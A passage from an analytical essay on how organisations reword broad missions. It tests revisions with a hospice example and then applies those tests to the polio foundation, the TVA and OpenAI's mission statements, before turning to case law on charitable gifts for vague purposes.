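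Berlan quotes a more suspicious description by Mark Moore, a Harvard scholar of public management. Moore wrote in 2000 that nonprofit leaders make a mission more abstract, then use the broader version to justify something they "wanted to carry on anyway". Or they insist that the mission is the same and that they are only pursuing it differently. Moore doesn't explain how an outsider could tell when leaders are doing this.

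### Testing a revision

Suppose a hospice charity exists "to provide free nursing at night to dying people in this county". A widow in the next county offers it a large house, on condition that it looks after patients there. The trustees delete the words "in this county" and accept. An investigator wants to know whether they changed their minds about whom the charity should help or simply wanted the house.

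She would probably begin with the minutes. If the trustees accepted the house in March and changed the purpose in June, the new purpose cannot have led to the decision. If they had been discussing the county limit for two years before the widow wrote, it may have. But dates can mislead, because an honest board may be slow to update its documents and a dishonest board, if it is careful, will change the wording first.

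She would also ask whether the old wording would have forbidden the decision. Here it would have, so the revision removed an obstacle. If the house had been inside the county, the trustees could have accepted it under the old wording, and they would probably have had some other motive for deleting the words. This check works only if the old purpose was narrow. A charity that exists to relieve suffering could accept a house anywhere without changing a word, so she can infer very little from the fact that a charity has never revised a broad mission.

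Next she could look at what the trustees gave up for the change. If they turned down other money because of the new purpose, or took on patients whom nobody would pay for, that is some evidence that they believe in it. The loss has to fall on the people who decided, and they must have expected it. If the county's own patients now wait longer for a nurse, the trustees themselves have lost nothing, and if the house turns out to have dry rot, they didn't knowingly accept that loss. For the same reason, it matters who decided. A director whose salary depends on the size of the charity is a worse judge of this revision than a panel that includes the county's doctors and patients' families.

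The trustees will also have given reasons, and some reasons are better grounds than others for abandoning an earlier commitment. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), the philosopher Richard Holton defines a resolution as an intention someone forms partly to overcome contrary inclinations she expects to have later. A man who resolves to stop smoking knows that he will want a cigarette at parties. If he reconsiders at the first party because he wants one, he is giving in to the desire the resolution was meant to defeat. Holton thinks people do better with a settled tendency not to reconsider in such circumstances. He also thinks it is reasonable to reconsider when things have changed so much that the resolution no longer serves its purpose, as when a doctor tells a man training for a marathon that he has a weak heart.

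According to Holton, temptation often changes what people judge best as well as what they want. The smoker at the party may sincerely believe that one cigarette will do no harm, but his sincerity doesn't make this a good time to reopen the question. The same applies to trustees looking at photographs of a large house.

Holton's account helps with the county limit if the investigator can find out why the founders included it. They may have watched a neighbouring hospice follow one legacy after another until it could no longer staff its own wards. In that case, the widow's offer is what they foresaw, and the trustees need a better reason to change the limit than the value of the house. But if a new hospital has begun to provide free night nursing to everyone in the county, the limit now prevents the charity from doing anything useful. The founders might have foreseen that too, but it is still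 a good reason to change the limit because it defeats the limit's purpose, which was to stop tempting gifts from drawing the charity away from its own patients.

A charity's mission differs somewhat from a personal resolution because the founders bind other people as well as themselves, including successors who may never have agreed to the limit. The founders may also have written "in this county" only because they all lived there. Without evidence that a restriction was meant to guard against a particular temptation, an investigator can't accuse trustees who remove it of yielding to that temptation.

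Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) suggests another check. The title comes from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster uses the term adaptive preference formation for cases like this, where people's preferences shift to fit what they can get without their choosing or noticing it. He contrasts it with learning from experience. Someone who has tried both town and country and prefers the town will probably still prefer it when a country cottage becomes available, whereas the fox would presumably want the grapes again if he could reach them.

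Suppose the hospice charity runs short of money and drops the word "free". The trustees explain that patients who pay feel more dignified. Some years later a legacy makes free nursing affordable again, and the trustees restore it at once. Their talk of dignity was sour grapes, and they should have said that they could not afford free care. If they keep the fees, it is harder to tell whether they have learned that patients really do prefer to pay or have grown used to the income.

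### Counting revisions

A single revision may give an investigator little evidence of whether a charity changed its purpose merely for convenience. If the charity has revised its purpose many times, she can check whether every change suited its interests.

Suppose that over ten years the hospice charity deletes "free", then "at night", then "in this county" from its mission, and changes "dying people" to "people who are ill" and "nursing" to "care". Each change lets it accept money it would otherwise have had to refuse. Suppose also that honest revisions favour an organisation's interests half the time, and convenient ones 95 per cent of the time. A single favourable revision is then 1.9 times (0.95/0.5) as likely if the charity is revising for convenience as if it is revising honestly.

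By the rules of probability, the investigator should multiply her odds by that figure, 1.9. If she started with odds of 1 to 4 that the charity revises for convenience, one favourable revision would raise them only to about 1 to 2. Five in a row would multiply them by 1.9⁵, or about 25, and bring them to about 6 to 1. A revision against the charity's interests would divide the odds by ten, because its likelihood is 0.05 if the charity revises for convenience and 0.5 if it revises honestly. After four favourable revisions and one unfavourable one, the odds would be about 1 to 3, close to where she started.

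The figure of 25 assumes that the five revisions were independent, like five tosses of a coin, but they may not have been. The trustees might have honestly come to believe that a large charity looks after patients better than a small one because it can train its staff and cover for them when they are ill. That one belief would lead them to charge fees, cross the county boundary and accept more kinds of patient. If the belief was as likely to suit the charity as not, an honest board had a 50 per cent chance of producing all five favourable revisions, not the 3 per cent that independence implies.

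The table is based on the assumption that each convenient revision has an independent 95 per cent chance of favouring the charity, so the chance that all five revisions in a row favour it is about 77 per cent.

| Assumption about honest revisions | Five favourable revisions multiply the odds by | Odds of convenience, starting from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, and half favour the charity | 25 | about 6 to 1 |
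| Even chance that one belief caused all five | 2.9 | about 3 to 4 |
| One belief certainly caused all five | 1.5 | about 2 to 5 |
| Independent, but 80 per cent favour the charity | 2.4 | about 3 to 5 |

The last row matters because assuming that honest revisions favour the organisation only half the time makes the critic's case look too strong. Organisations that often revise their missions against their own interests tend to close, and few boards adopt a purpose that they expect to be bad at. If 80 per cent of honest revisions favour the organisation anyway, even five independent revisions in its favour are weak evidence that the rewriting was merely convenient. A critic can also mislead herself by choosing which revisions to count. If she studies a company such as OpenAI, which has reworded its mission more than once, she has to include the changes that nobody complained about.

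To judge whether the five revisions reflect one honest belief or are just excuses, the investigator could look for a consequence of the belief that the trustees would dislike. If large charities are better for patients, this one should consider merging into a national hospice organisation that already has a director. If the trustees favour size only when their own charity is the one growing, that is stronger evidence of excuse-making than the five revisions are.

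### The polio foundation's new mission

The foundation's original wording would have ruled out a campaign against birth defects, so the revision removed a real obstacle. In the founding statement reproduced by the Disability History Museum, Roosevelt gave the foundation's general purpose as leading the fight "on every phase of this sickness", meaning polio. The revision also came before the new programme and followed long preparation. Dron found that O'Connor had asked a member of his staff, Melvin Glasser, to study a change of course as early as 1953, when the vaccine was still only promising.

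By Holton's standard, the foundation had an excellent reason to reconsider, because a commitment to fight polio loses most of its point when polio has almost gone. O'Connor justified the new focus on birth defects by calling them the country's largest unmet medical problem of childhood, a claim people could check without relying on the foundation.

The foundation's choice of a new cause looks harder to justify. It considered geriatrics, mental health, arthritis, the common cold, dental health and juvenile delinquency, among other fields. Dron does not list closing down among the options. The new cause had to keep the volunteers and appeal to small donors in every region and social class, so the foundation hired pollsters to help find one. They advised it to help children and to stress the hope of a scientific solution. Glasser wrote to O'Connor in 1954 that people gave partly out of "fantasy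 hope", and that even a slight promise of an eventual cure would be enough to sustain it. Birth defects met these requirements well. They were also much harder to eliminate than polio, and Dron observes that this ensured the programme would last.

The foundation's staff worried about the programme's drawbacks, but these mostly affected other people. They expected to turn away the largest group of children with birth defects, those with mental disabilities or several malformations at once, because doctors could do little for them. The foundation did keep paying for the care of polio patients. According to a summary of Baghdady and Maddock's article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the foundation lost donations, volunteers and public support after first broadening its mission, and recovered once it had narrowed its focus to birth defects. The loss shows that a broad mission can hurt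 fundraising, but it isn't evidence of sacrifice, because the foundation had chosen the programme in the hope of keeping its supporters. While preparing for the announcement, O'Connor expected someone to ask whether the new programme was "a blank check to do whatever you choose".

Polio's decline gave the foundation a good reason to drop its old goal. But its leaders seem to have decided early on that the organisation would continue, and then looked for a goal that would allow it to. If the polls had favoured dental health, the leaders might well have chosen that. Birth defects were therefore partly a goal of convenience. Even so, children with spina bifida received treatment, and donors who had given to defeat polio had little reason to complain that the foundation had abandoned the fight.

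The foundation's later history includes a plainer case of wording that followed a decision. It launched a campaign against premature birth in 2003 and added prematurity to its mission statement in 2005. The change is less suspicious than its timing alone would make it look, because the new words described work the foundation had openly done for decades. Virginia Apgar, one of its senior doctors, had drawn attention to premature birth as early as 1960, and the foundation had funded intensive care for newborn babies since the 1970s.

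### The TVA's old doctrine

The TVA is harder to test because it did not have to rewrite its mission. "Grass roots" applied to the colleges and the Farm Bureau's members, but would have applied equally well to tenant farmers. An investigator therefore has to look for changes in how the TVA's leaders interpreted the phrase, and compare those changes with what the leaders did.

It is unclear whether the doctrine guided the TVA's practice from the start or was devised later to justify it. The TVA was working through the colleges by 1934, and David Lilienthal, one of its original directors, gave the doctrine its best-known statement in a book ten years later. That order suggests a later justification, but officials had used the same language in the 1930s, and some of them had believed in local control before they joined.

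The Tennessee Valley Authority's chosen reading of "grass roots" won it the support of powerful people in the valley, which it needed to protect its electricity programme. Those who shaped the reading also benefited from it. Harcourt Morgan, the director responsible for agriculture, was a former president of the University of Tennessee, and he handed that work to institutions like the one he had led. He may have done so because he knew them and thought they were good at it.

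The TVA gave up public control of land that it had meant to keep, and it quarrelled with other federal agencies. But its agricultural staff had never wanted the land policy, so they were giving up something that other people valued. A tenant farmer would also have had trouble objecting, because the only promise he could point to was that the TVA would work with local people, which it was doing. Conservationists had firmer grounds, because the early land policy was a definite commitment and they could show that the TVA had reversed it.

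Selznick thought that an agency in the TVA's position had to reach an agreement with somebody, and that its leaders mostly did not see how far the agreement would change the agency. He did not accuse them of cynicism. His account rests largely on his own interviews and reading of the files, and a defender of the TVA could reply that without the colleges it might have had no agricultural programme. Even so, if its leaders had named the tenants in the doctrine from the start, they would have had to argue openly for leaving the tenants out.

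## What has OpenAI's mission permitted and prevented?

Investigators have more evidence from OpenAI than from either the polio foundation or the TVA. OpenAI has reworded its mission several times, and has also kept broad phrases while changing the actions it justified with them. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and American nonprofits of its kind must describe their mission each year on a public tax return, so outsiders can compare the wording with the decisions.

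### The wording in the tax returns

In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) extracted the mission from all nine of OpenAI's tax returns for 2016 to 2024. OpenAI first described its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without the pressure of having to earn a profit. It also wanted to help the world build safe AI, spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible, and "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way".

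| Tax year | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | Nothing (original wording) |
| 2018 and 2019 | Deleted the sentence about working as part of a larger community and sharing plans openly |
| 2020 | Deleted "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Replaced "advance digital intelligence" with "build general-purpose artificial intelligence", and helping the world build safe AI with developing and deploying it |
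| 2022 and 2023 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Replaced the whole statement with "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

OpenAI's mission statement had six versions and therefore changed five times, not six, as Gioino (2026) counts in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. OpenAI used the word "safely" only in its returns for 2022 and 2023, not in every earlier return, as Gioino reports. It had, however, mentioned "safe" AI technology from the start.

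The tax years make the changes look earlier than they were. An OpenAI officer signed the return for 2018 in November 2019, according to the copy reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*. Altman signed the return for 2024 in November 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI agreed a new corporate structure with two state attorneys general.

Before the 2021 revision, OpenAI's mission was to act in the way most likely to benefit humanity, which required it to compare its options and take the best one. The revision loosened this to building AI that benefits humanity, which only requires OpenAI to do some good. The revision also made OpenAI the builder, whereas under the original wording it could have succeeded by helping other laboratories make their systems safe.

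Deleting "as a whole" probably changed little. The phrase suggests that the mission concerns the total benefit to humanity, while "all of humanity", which OpenAI adopted in its tax return for 2024, sounds more like a promise to each person.

OpenAI made its stated mission more demanding by adding "safely", since a system that benefits people could now fall short by being unsafe. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 also described its affiliates as legally bound to the mission, and gave the example of following "uncompromised principles of safety and broad benefit", "unencumbered by profit incentives". The return for 2023 states the same mission and still describes the affiliates as legally bound to it, but omits the example.

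### A sentence from 2018

OpenAI had already published the mission sentence from its 2024 tax return in its Charter in April 2018, with a definition of AGI added. It therefore had two official missions for more than six years. On its tax returns, OpenAI promised safe AI and freedom from financial pressure, but it left both out of the Charter's mission sentence.

Critics who say OpenAI abandoned its old mission in the 2024 return are therefore partly wrong about the timing. But in the Charter, OpenAI follows the mission sentence with promises to do research to make AGI safe and to encourage other developers to adopt that research. On its own, the mission on the tax return no longer includes any standard of safety.

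Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote in January 2016 that the organisation considered only one goal immutable, and he called everything else "a tactic". That goal opens the mission on OpenAI's first tax return. By the 2021 return, OpenAI had removed "advance digital intelligence", "most likely" and "as a whole" from the mission's wording. Brockman could reply that the underlying goal had not changed, and it would be hard to prove him wrong because the goal is so broad.

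His statement also shows how few decisions the founders meant the mission to settle. If everything except benefit to humanity is a tactic, the nonprofit form, the publication of research and the refusal to seek profits can all be changed. Brockman did promise that OpenAI would be open about any change of approach, unless openness seemed unsafe.

### From sharing research to withholding it

Ilya Sutskever, another founder and OpenAI's research director, had already given "open" a narrower meaning. In an email to his fellow founders in January 2016, he wrote that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped recruitment. OpenAI published the email in 2024 while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who had helped found and fund the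 organisation.

The email is evidence against the charge that OpenAI invented a new meaning of "open" when secrecy became profitable, because Sutskever had that meaning in mind years before OpenAI had a product to protect. But he held it privately, while OpenAI said in its tax returns for 2016 and 2017 that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly. A researcher who joined because of what OpenAI said publicly could fairly complain that nobody had told her what Sutskever meant by "open".

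OpenAI was publishing most of its research in 2018, but it warned in its Charter that year that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote text, because it feared misuse. It released the full model that November, ten days before signing the tax return from which it had deleted the sentence about openness.

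In *Our principles*, Altman calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect, but says it led OpenAI to "iterative deployment", releasing AI in stages so that society can adapt to each one. That lesson is coherent, but it lets a company give people access to a model without showing them how it works. If OpenAI had followed only the evidence about openness, the experience might have led it to publish more.

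When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a technical report that omitted the model's size, training data and training method. It gave two reasons, safety and "the competitive landscape". OpenAI's Charter had included the first as a reason to publish less, but not the second. OpenAI's tax return for 2023 nevertheless lists the GPT-4 report as an example of "publishing widely-impactful research". In August 2025, however, OpenAI moved towards openness by releasing two models that anyone could download and run.

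The mission allowed each of these decisions. Publishing the technology can benefit humanity by letting outsiders check and improve it, but so can withholding it, by keeping it from people who would misuse it. The deleted sentence about openness would have been more useful to critics, who could have compared it with what OpenAI published.

### Paying for the computers

OpenAI says its founders realised in 2017 that building AGI would take far more computing power than donations could buy. By its account, they and Musk agreed that a for-profit company was the next step, but the talks failed because Musk wanted majority ownership and control. OpenAI supports this account with emails from the period, which it chose during a lawsuit in which Musk tells a different story. The emails do show that the founders were discussing a for-profit company before they published the Charter.

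The amounts raised support OpenAI's claim about costs. According to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, an index of the nonprofit's tax returns, it received about $131 million in contributions from 2016 to 2019. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, and Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than seven times the total of those four years of donations.

But whether OpenAI needed that much money depends on what it was trying to do. A laboratory that wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" could have done useful research on a smaller budget. In the Charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge to be effective. The costs result from its decision to work there, so they cannot by themselves show that the mission required that decision.

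OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary accepted some unusual limits. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* reports that OpenAI capped Microsoft's profits at 100 times its initial investment and gave it no seat on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI also advised investors to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation". An ordinary technology company would have little reason to offer such terms, so the mission, or the people who believed in it, probably made a difference.

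OpenAI gave up its profit cap once investors were willing to bargain over it. A cap of 100 times their investment matters little while a company is small, because no investor is close to reaching it, but it limits them once they expect to earn more. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would turn into debt unless it adopted a structure without profit caps. It agreed to such a structure in October 2025.

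OpenAI once treated its mission as a reason not to sell products. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's July 2019 announcement of its Microsoft deal. OpenAI wrote that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus", so it planned to license its technology instead. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which it then listed in its tax return among its steps towards AI that benefits all humanity. OpenAI may have changed its mind honestly, since it had learned a great deal about its models in three years, but the wording of the mission supported both decisions equally well.

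### What counts as AGI?

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft used a term from OpenAI's mission, AGI, to set a legal limit. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The nonprofit would then control the technology free of its largest investor.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and lawyers could argue for years about whether a system met that definition. According to a report in *The Information* that Willison summarises, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a different test in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

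An accountant can apply that figure much more easily than the Charter's definition, but it doesn't meet Richardson's conditions for a specification. A company could earn $100 billion from a program that does one task well, or build a system that outperforms most workers and give it away. The threshold also meant that Microsoft's rights could not lapse until OpenAI was able to pay its early investors in full. The companies used investors' returns to define the decisive moment at which the clause was supposed to put humanity's interests ahead of investors' interests.

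In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they announced terms under which Microsoft keeps a licence until 2032 and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on OpenAI's technological progress. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer has any effect. OpenAI also gained from the exchange, because Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive.

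### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The mission was tested on 17 November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board controlled the whole organisation, and its directors owed their duty to the mission, not to investors. When they announced the dismissal, they also said that OpenAI's structure existed to advance its mission and that they were fully committed to it.

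More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the directors resign and threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. They too appealed to the mission, accusing the directors of lacking care for it and saying that OpenAI's leadership team had proposed the board's resignation as the best way to serve it. According to the letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

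That remark follows from the mission's wording, though it sounded absurd to many people. If the directors believed that OpenAI under Altman was a danger to humanity, they could argue that closing it would benefit humanity. Employees could make the same argument for keeping it together if they believed that a ruined OpenAI would leave AGI to less careful companies. Both arguments relied on forecasts that nobody could test in a week.

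Both sides also had other motives. Many employees expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Microsoft and other investors wanted to protect their money and Sam Altman, who had raised it. None of this shows that the employees were insincere about the mission. An engineer can believe that her work benefits humanity and also stand to become rich from it, and she doesn't have to choose between the two reasons until they conflict.

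Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The outcome fits Cyert and March's description of an organisation as a coalition. Everyone endorsed the official goal, and the employees won because the company was worth little without them.

The mission widened the directors' choices by giving them the authority to ignore investors and letting them consider an outcome that directors of an ordinary company could hardly have defended to shareholders. It constrained Altman and the investors, though for less than a week.

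The directors might have done better with a narrower rule. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. If OpenAI had required its chief executive to inform the board before any major release, the directors could have pointed to a breach without arguing about what benefits humanity. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded that the old one had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", which is the kind of finding a broad mission tends to produce.

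### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI's most definite statement about when it would act against its own interests is the Charter's promise to stop competing with a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that is close to AGI. In March 2026, critics argued that it was time for OpenAI to keep that promise.

A critic making that argument has to show that a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, that it will probably reach AGI before OpenAI, and that it has roughly a better-than-even chance of doing so within two years. Anthropic was the obvious candidate. It has presented itself as a company concerned with safety, and its founders include Dario Amodei, whom OpenAI listed as its research director in its return for 2018.

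OpenAI could dispute each step. It never explained whose values a rival must share, and it alone decides whether a rival qualifies. The two-year forecast is only a "typical" trigger. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, so a rival was not automatically entitled to help.

The phrase "before we do" makes the promise easiest to apply when one company has a long lead, which is when it is least needed. OpenAI justified the promise by citing its fear of a race that left no time for safety precautions. That danger is greatest when two companies are almost level, and then each can truthfully say that the other is not clearly ahead.

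OpenAI did not appear to be preparing to stand aside at the time. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, reports that Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its AI, and that the government then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 28 February, OpenAI signed an agreement with the Department of War. An admirer of Anthropic might see the refusal as evidence that Anthropic was the safety-conscious project OpenAI had promised to help. OpenAI could answer that a government will use AI anyway and that OpenAI's involvement makes this safer. The Charter's wording does not settle which of them is right.

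### The principles of April 2026

Altman published *Our principles* the following month. Its five headings are democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. As Desmarais points out, the document contains no promise to step aside for a rival.

The passage closest to the Charter's promise is about pausing. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This covers some situations that the Charter does not, since OpenAI might have to wait even if no rival were ahead. But Altman doesn't say what would trigger a pause, or that OpenAI would let somebody else finish first. A critic would find it harder to describe a breach of this expectation than a breach of the Charter's promise.

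OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in August 2026, but readers cannot tell whether it remains in force or the new principles replaced it. If they replaced it, OpenAI has withdrawn its most demanding promise, which was to help a qualifying rival. The ambiguity gives OpenAI more room to interpret its mission, because it can cite the Charter to show its willingness to make sacrifices and the principles to show its current priorities.

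In the same document, Altman also promises that OpenAI "will be transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". This promise is among the easiest for an outsider to check, starting with the document itself. OpenAI dated the principles, but it did not list how they differ from the Charter or explain why it had left out the promise to assist a rival. Altman says generally that OpenAI must be adaptable because the future is unpredictable, and he acknowledges that it has become "a much larger force in the world". Neither point explains why a larger OpenAI should be less willing to stop competing.

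A defender could say that OpenAI promised transparency only about later changes, so it has not broken the promise, and the next revision will test whether OpenAI keeps it. As an example of what such a change might involve, Altman says that OpenAI may have to give up some empowerment for more resilience.

In the principles, Altman also uses "universal prosperity" to justify decisions already under way: OpenAI's purchases of computing power, its vertical integration and its data centres around the world. His argument that more infrastructure will make AI cheaper is economically reasonable, and OpenAI's free version of ChatGPT gives it some support.

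But OpenAI had other reasons for buying computing power long before it gave this one. In 2018 it wanted to be at the cutting edge, and in 2019 it said increasingly powerful AI needed a lot of capital. Google and Microsoft, which have different missions, have also spent enormous sums on data centres. That suggests a company in OpenAI's position would probably have bought the computers without believing in universal prosperity. Altman's explanation may still be sincere, since people often have several reasons for the same purchase. It would be more convincing if he had named something the belief stops OpenAI from doing, such as selling most of its new capacity to the highest bidder.

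### Two critics and a defence

In *Empire of AI* (2025), her book about OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao argues that the mission is so vague that it "can be interpreted and reinterpreted" to direct talent, money and resources wherever the person in charge wants them. She compares the mission with the motto of the French Revolution, which Napoleon adapted to his own purposes.

In *Decolonizing the Future*, an interview by Hendrix (2025), Hao gives a good example of how the mission can excuse a particular decision. Workers in Kenya read violent and sexually abusive text so that OpenAI could build a filter for its models. The work paid about $2 an hour and, by her account, badly damaged the mental health of at least one man she interviewed. She recalls that when she asked OpenAI about this for a newspaper article, the company answered that the work was necessary to achieve its mission. Hao wondered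 whom OpenAI counted as part of humanity. A safer product for millions of users could outweigh the harm to the workers if the mission is about total benefit, but not if it promises a benefit to each person. Even the total reading does not explain why OpenAI could not have paid the workers more.

PrometheusRoot's review of Hao's *Empire of AI* objects that she treats the mission as manipulation when it also rests on an open question, whether AGI is coming. If it is, the people racing to control it may have reasons that look like excuses to someone who thinks it is not. The reviewer also complains that Hao never shows that OpenAI could have stayed at the frontier as a pure nonprofit. That is a fair criticism of her history, but it doesn't weaken her point about the wording, because a mission can be vague enough to excuse anything even if the people who use it are sincere.

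Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI had removed "safely" and the words about financial return from the mission statement in its 2024 tax filing, around the time it was becoming a more conventional company. He reads this as an explicit signal that OpenAI now puts profit above safety. He also argues that, since neither the foundation nor the company mentions safety in its mission, outsiders will find it hard to hold either board accountable for safety.

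Ebrahim's second claim is stronger than his first. A missing word makes a complaint harder to bring, whatever the reason for removing it. The deletion is weaker evidence of OpenAI's priorities. Ebrahim himself notes that OpenAI still mentions safety when it discusses its mission elsewhere, and the new structure includes a safety committee that can halt releases. OpenAI also kept the old phrase "safely benefits humanity" in another part of the same 2024 return, where it describes the year's work. If OpenAI had meant the deletion as a signal, it would presumably have removed the word there too.

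OpenAI says its goal of benefiting humanity never changed. In a statement quoted by Gioino, it says it rephrased its mission and planned to achieve it mainly by trying to build safe AGI and share the benefits. It explains that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". On this view, OpenAI had to change its approach because it learned that AGI would be expensive, that investors would pay for it but donors would not, and that releasing models gradually was safer than publishing everything.

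Much of this is plausible, and the donation figures support part of it. But continuity of purpose is not evidence of anything when the purpose is as broad as "benefiting humanity". OpenAI could have defended almost any choice as a new approach to the same goal, including staying small, merging with Google or closing.

### Testing the revisions

Most of OpenAI's changes removed something that might have embarrassed it, but counting them gives a less clear result than the critics might expect. Suppose that deleting the sentence about openness, shifting to building AI and cutting the text to one sentence all favoured OpenAI, adding "safely" went against its interests, and removing "as a whole" did neither. With the invented probabilities from the hospice example and starting odds of 1 to 4, the odds that OpenAI was revising for convenience fall to about 1 to 6. If an investigator ignores "safely"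 because OpenAI already promised "safe AI technology" in the next sentence, the odds rise to about 1.7 to 1. The count is little use here because one adverb that OpenAI gave up nothing to add should not make that much difference.

The changes were also related. In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI had already predicted that it would publish less, planned to build AGI directly, and written the sentence that it put on its tax return seven years later. Much of the rewording on its tax returns brought them into line with the Charter. Anyone investigating whether OpenAI changed its purpose for convenience should therefore look most closely at the Charter.

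The Charter's timing is suspicious, because OpenAI wrote it after its founders had begun to discuss a for-profit company and published it about a year before they created one. In it, OpenAI said it expected to need "substantial resources", and it did not repeat the pledge about financial return. But it also promised to stop competing with a qualifying rival, a promise no board would make just to make fundraising easier. Keeping that promise required little in 2018, when AGI seemed far away, but the people who made it could not be sure that this would remain true.

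OpenAI is harder to defend on Holton's account of resolutions. The founders wrote that they would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", so they foresaw that money might lead them away from what was best for humanity. The pledge was meant to hold when they needed money. OpenAI can reply that it had badly underestimated the cost of AGI, and that a pledge no longer serves its purpose if it prevents an organisation from doing its work. That reply succeeds only if OpenAI's work was to build AGI itself. In 2016 it had described its work as helping the world to build safe AI, which it could have continued with donations.

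An investigator can also check whether OpenAI has given up things it wanted, as it sometimes should if its methods really follow the evidence about what benefits humanity. Its training pauses in the summer of 2026 are more useful evidence of this than any wording, though a company that fears an accident also has selfish reasons to pause. Helping a better-placed rival would be the clearest example, but the principles contain no commitment to do so.

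The wording of OpenAI's tax returns does not fully fit either the critics' account or OpenAI's. In November 2024, Altman signed a return that still described the mission as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", although OpenAI had already accepted $6.6 billion from investors who wanted the caps on their profits removed. That is odd if OpenAI was removing awkward words to please investors. OpenAI also added "safely" to the mission statement for 2022 and removed it for 2024, but left it in the small print of the 2024 form, which is equally odd if it was carefully rephrasing a constant goal.

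Inattention may explain these better than either motive. Berlan found that many nonprofits reworded their purpose in the year when the tax authorities redesigned the form, and an accountant who copies last year's text isn't making a judgement about what benefits humanity. The Charter may have stayed online for a similar reason. OpenAI would probably have deleted it if the company were determined to escape its promise to a rival, and would probably have repeated the promise in 2026 if it still felt bound by it.

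## Can the law hold an organisation to a broad purpose?

If someone could take OpenAI to court for breaking its promises, it would matter less whether OpenAI still feels bound by them. Judges have dealt with broad purposes for more than two centuries, first in disputes over charitable gifts, where they refused to enforce some purposes because the wording was too broad. Later, in disputes over what companies may do, they enforced narrow purposes until lawyers learned to write broad ones.

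### Gifts for "benevolence"

Ann Cracherode left the rest of her estate to the Bishop of Durham, to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. Her relatives challenged the gift. The bishop did not claim the money for himself, and nobody suggested he would misuse it. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), Sir William Grant nevertheless decided in the relatives' favour, and the Lord Chancellor, Lord Eldon, upheld his decision a year later.

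A trustee must use the property he holds for other people or for a stated purpose, and a court can make him do so. Grant reasoned that if no court could ever find that the bishop had misspent the money, the bishop would not be a trustee, because "an uncontrollable power of disposition would be ownership, and not trust". Benevolence and liberality could cover almost any generous act, even a present to a rich friend, so a judge could not have identified a misuse. Grant and Eldon concluded that such a purpose did not bind the bishop at all.

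A gift simply "to charity" would have succeeded, though it sounds just as broad, because "charity" had a legal meaning. Judges had developed that meaning from a list of good causes in a statute of 1601, which included relieving the poor, supporting schools and repairing bridges. They could compare a new cause with the ones they had already accepted, much as Dworkin expected his children to work out what is unfair from standard cases. They had no similar body of decisions about benevolence.

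The House of Lords applied the rule to a more carefully worded will in *Chichester Diocesan Fund v Simpson* (1944). Caleb Diplock had told his executors to give the residue of his estate to "charitable or benevolent" objects of their choice, and they had paid more than £200,000 to 139 charities before his relatives objected. With one judge dissenting, the Lords held that the gift was void because the word "or" allowed the executors to choose something benevolent that was not charitable. It made no difference that they had not done so. If Diplock had written "charitable and benevolent", the gift would have been valid. The relatives later recovered money from many of the charities.

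The invented AI company had more options because its mission could be read in more than one way, but the same kind of ambiguity invalidated the gift in Diplock's will. The judges would uphold the gift only if every use the wording permitted was charitable, so anyone drafting a charitable purpose has a strong reason to avoid ambiguity.

New Zealand's regulator, Charities Services, applies much the same test to organisations that want to register as charities. According to its *Broad purposes*, an organisation that exists to "promote social wellbeing" might help isolated elderly people, which is charitable, or put on social events, which is not. The regulator suggests the wording "to promote social inclusion for elderly people at risk of isolation" instead. It also objects to "raise the standard of life", because an organisation could pursue that by feeding poor families or by helping local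 businesses to grow. Helping businesses gives their owners too much private benefit unless the area is deprived. Organisations may still include phrases such as "contributing to a fair and equal society" in a separate list of principles, as long as carrying out the principles is not one of their purposes.

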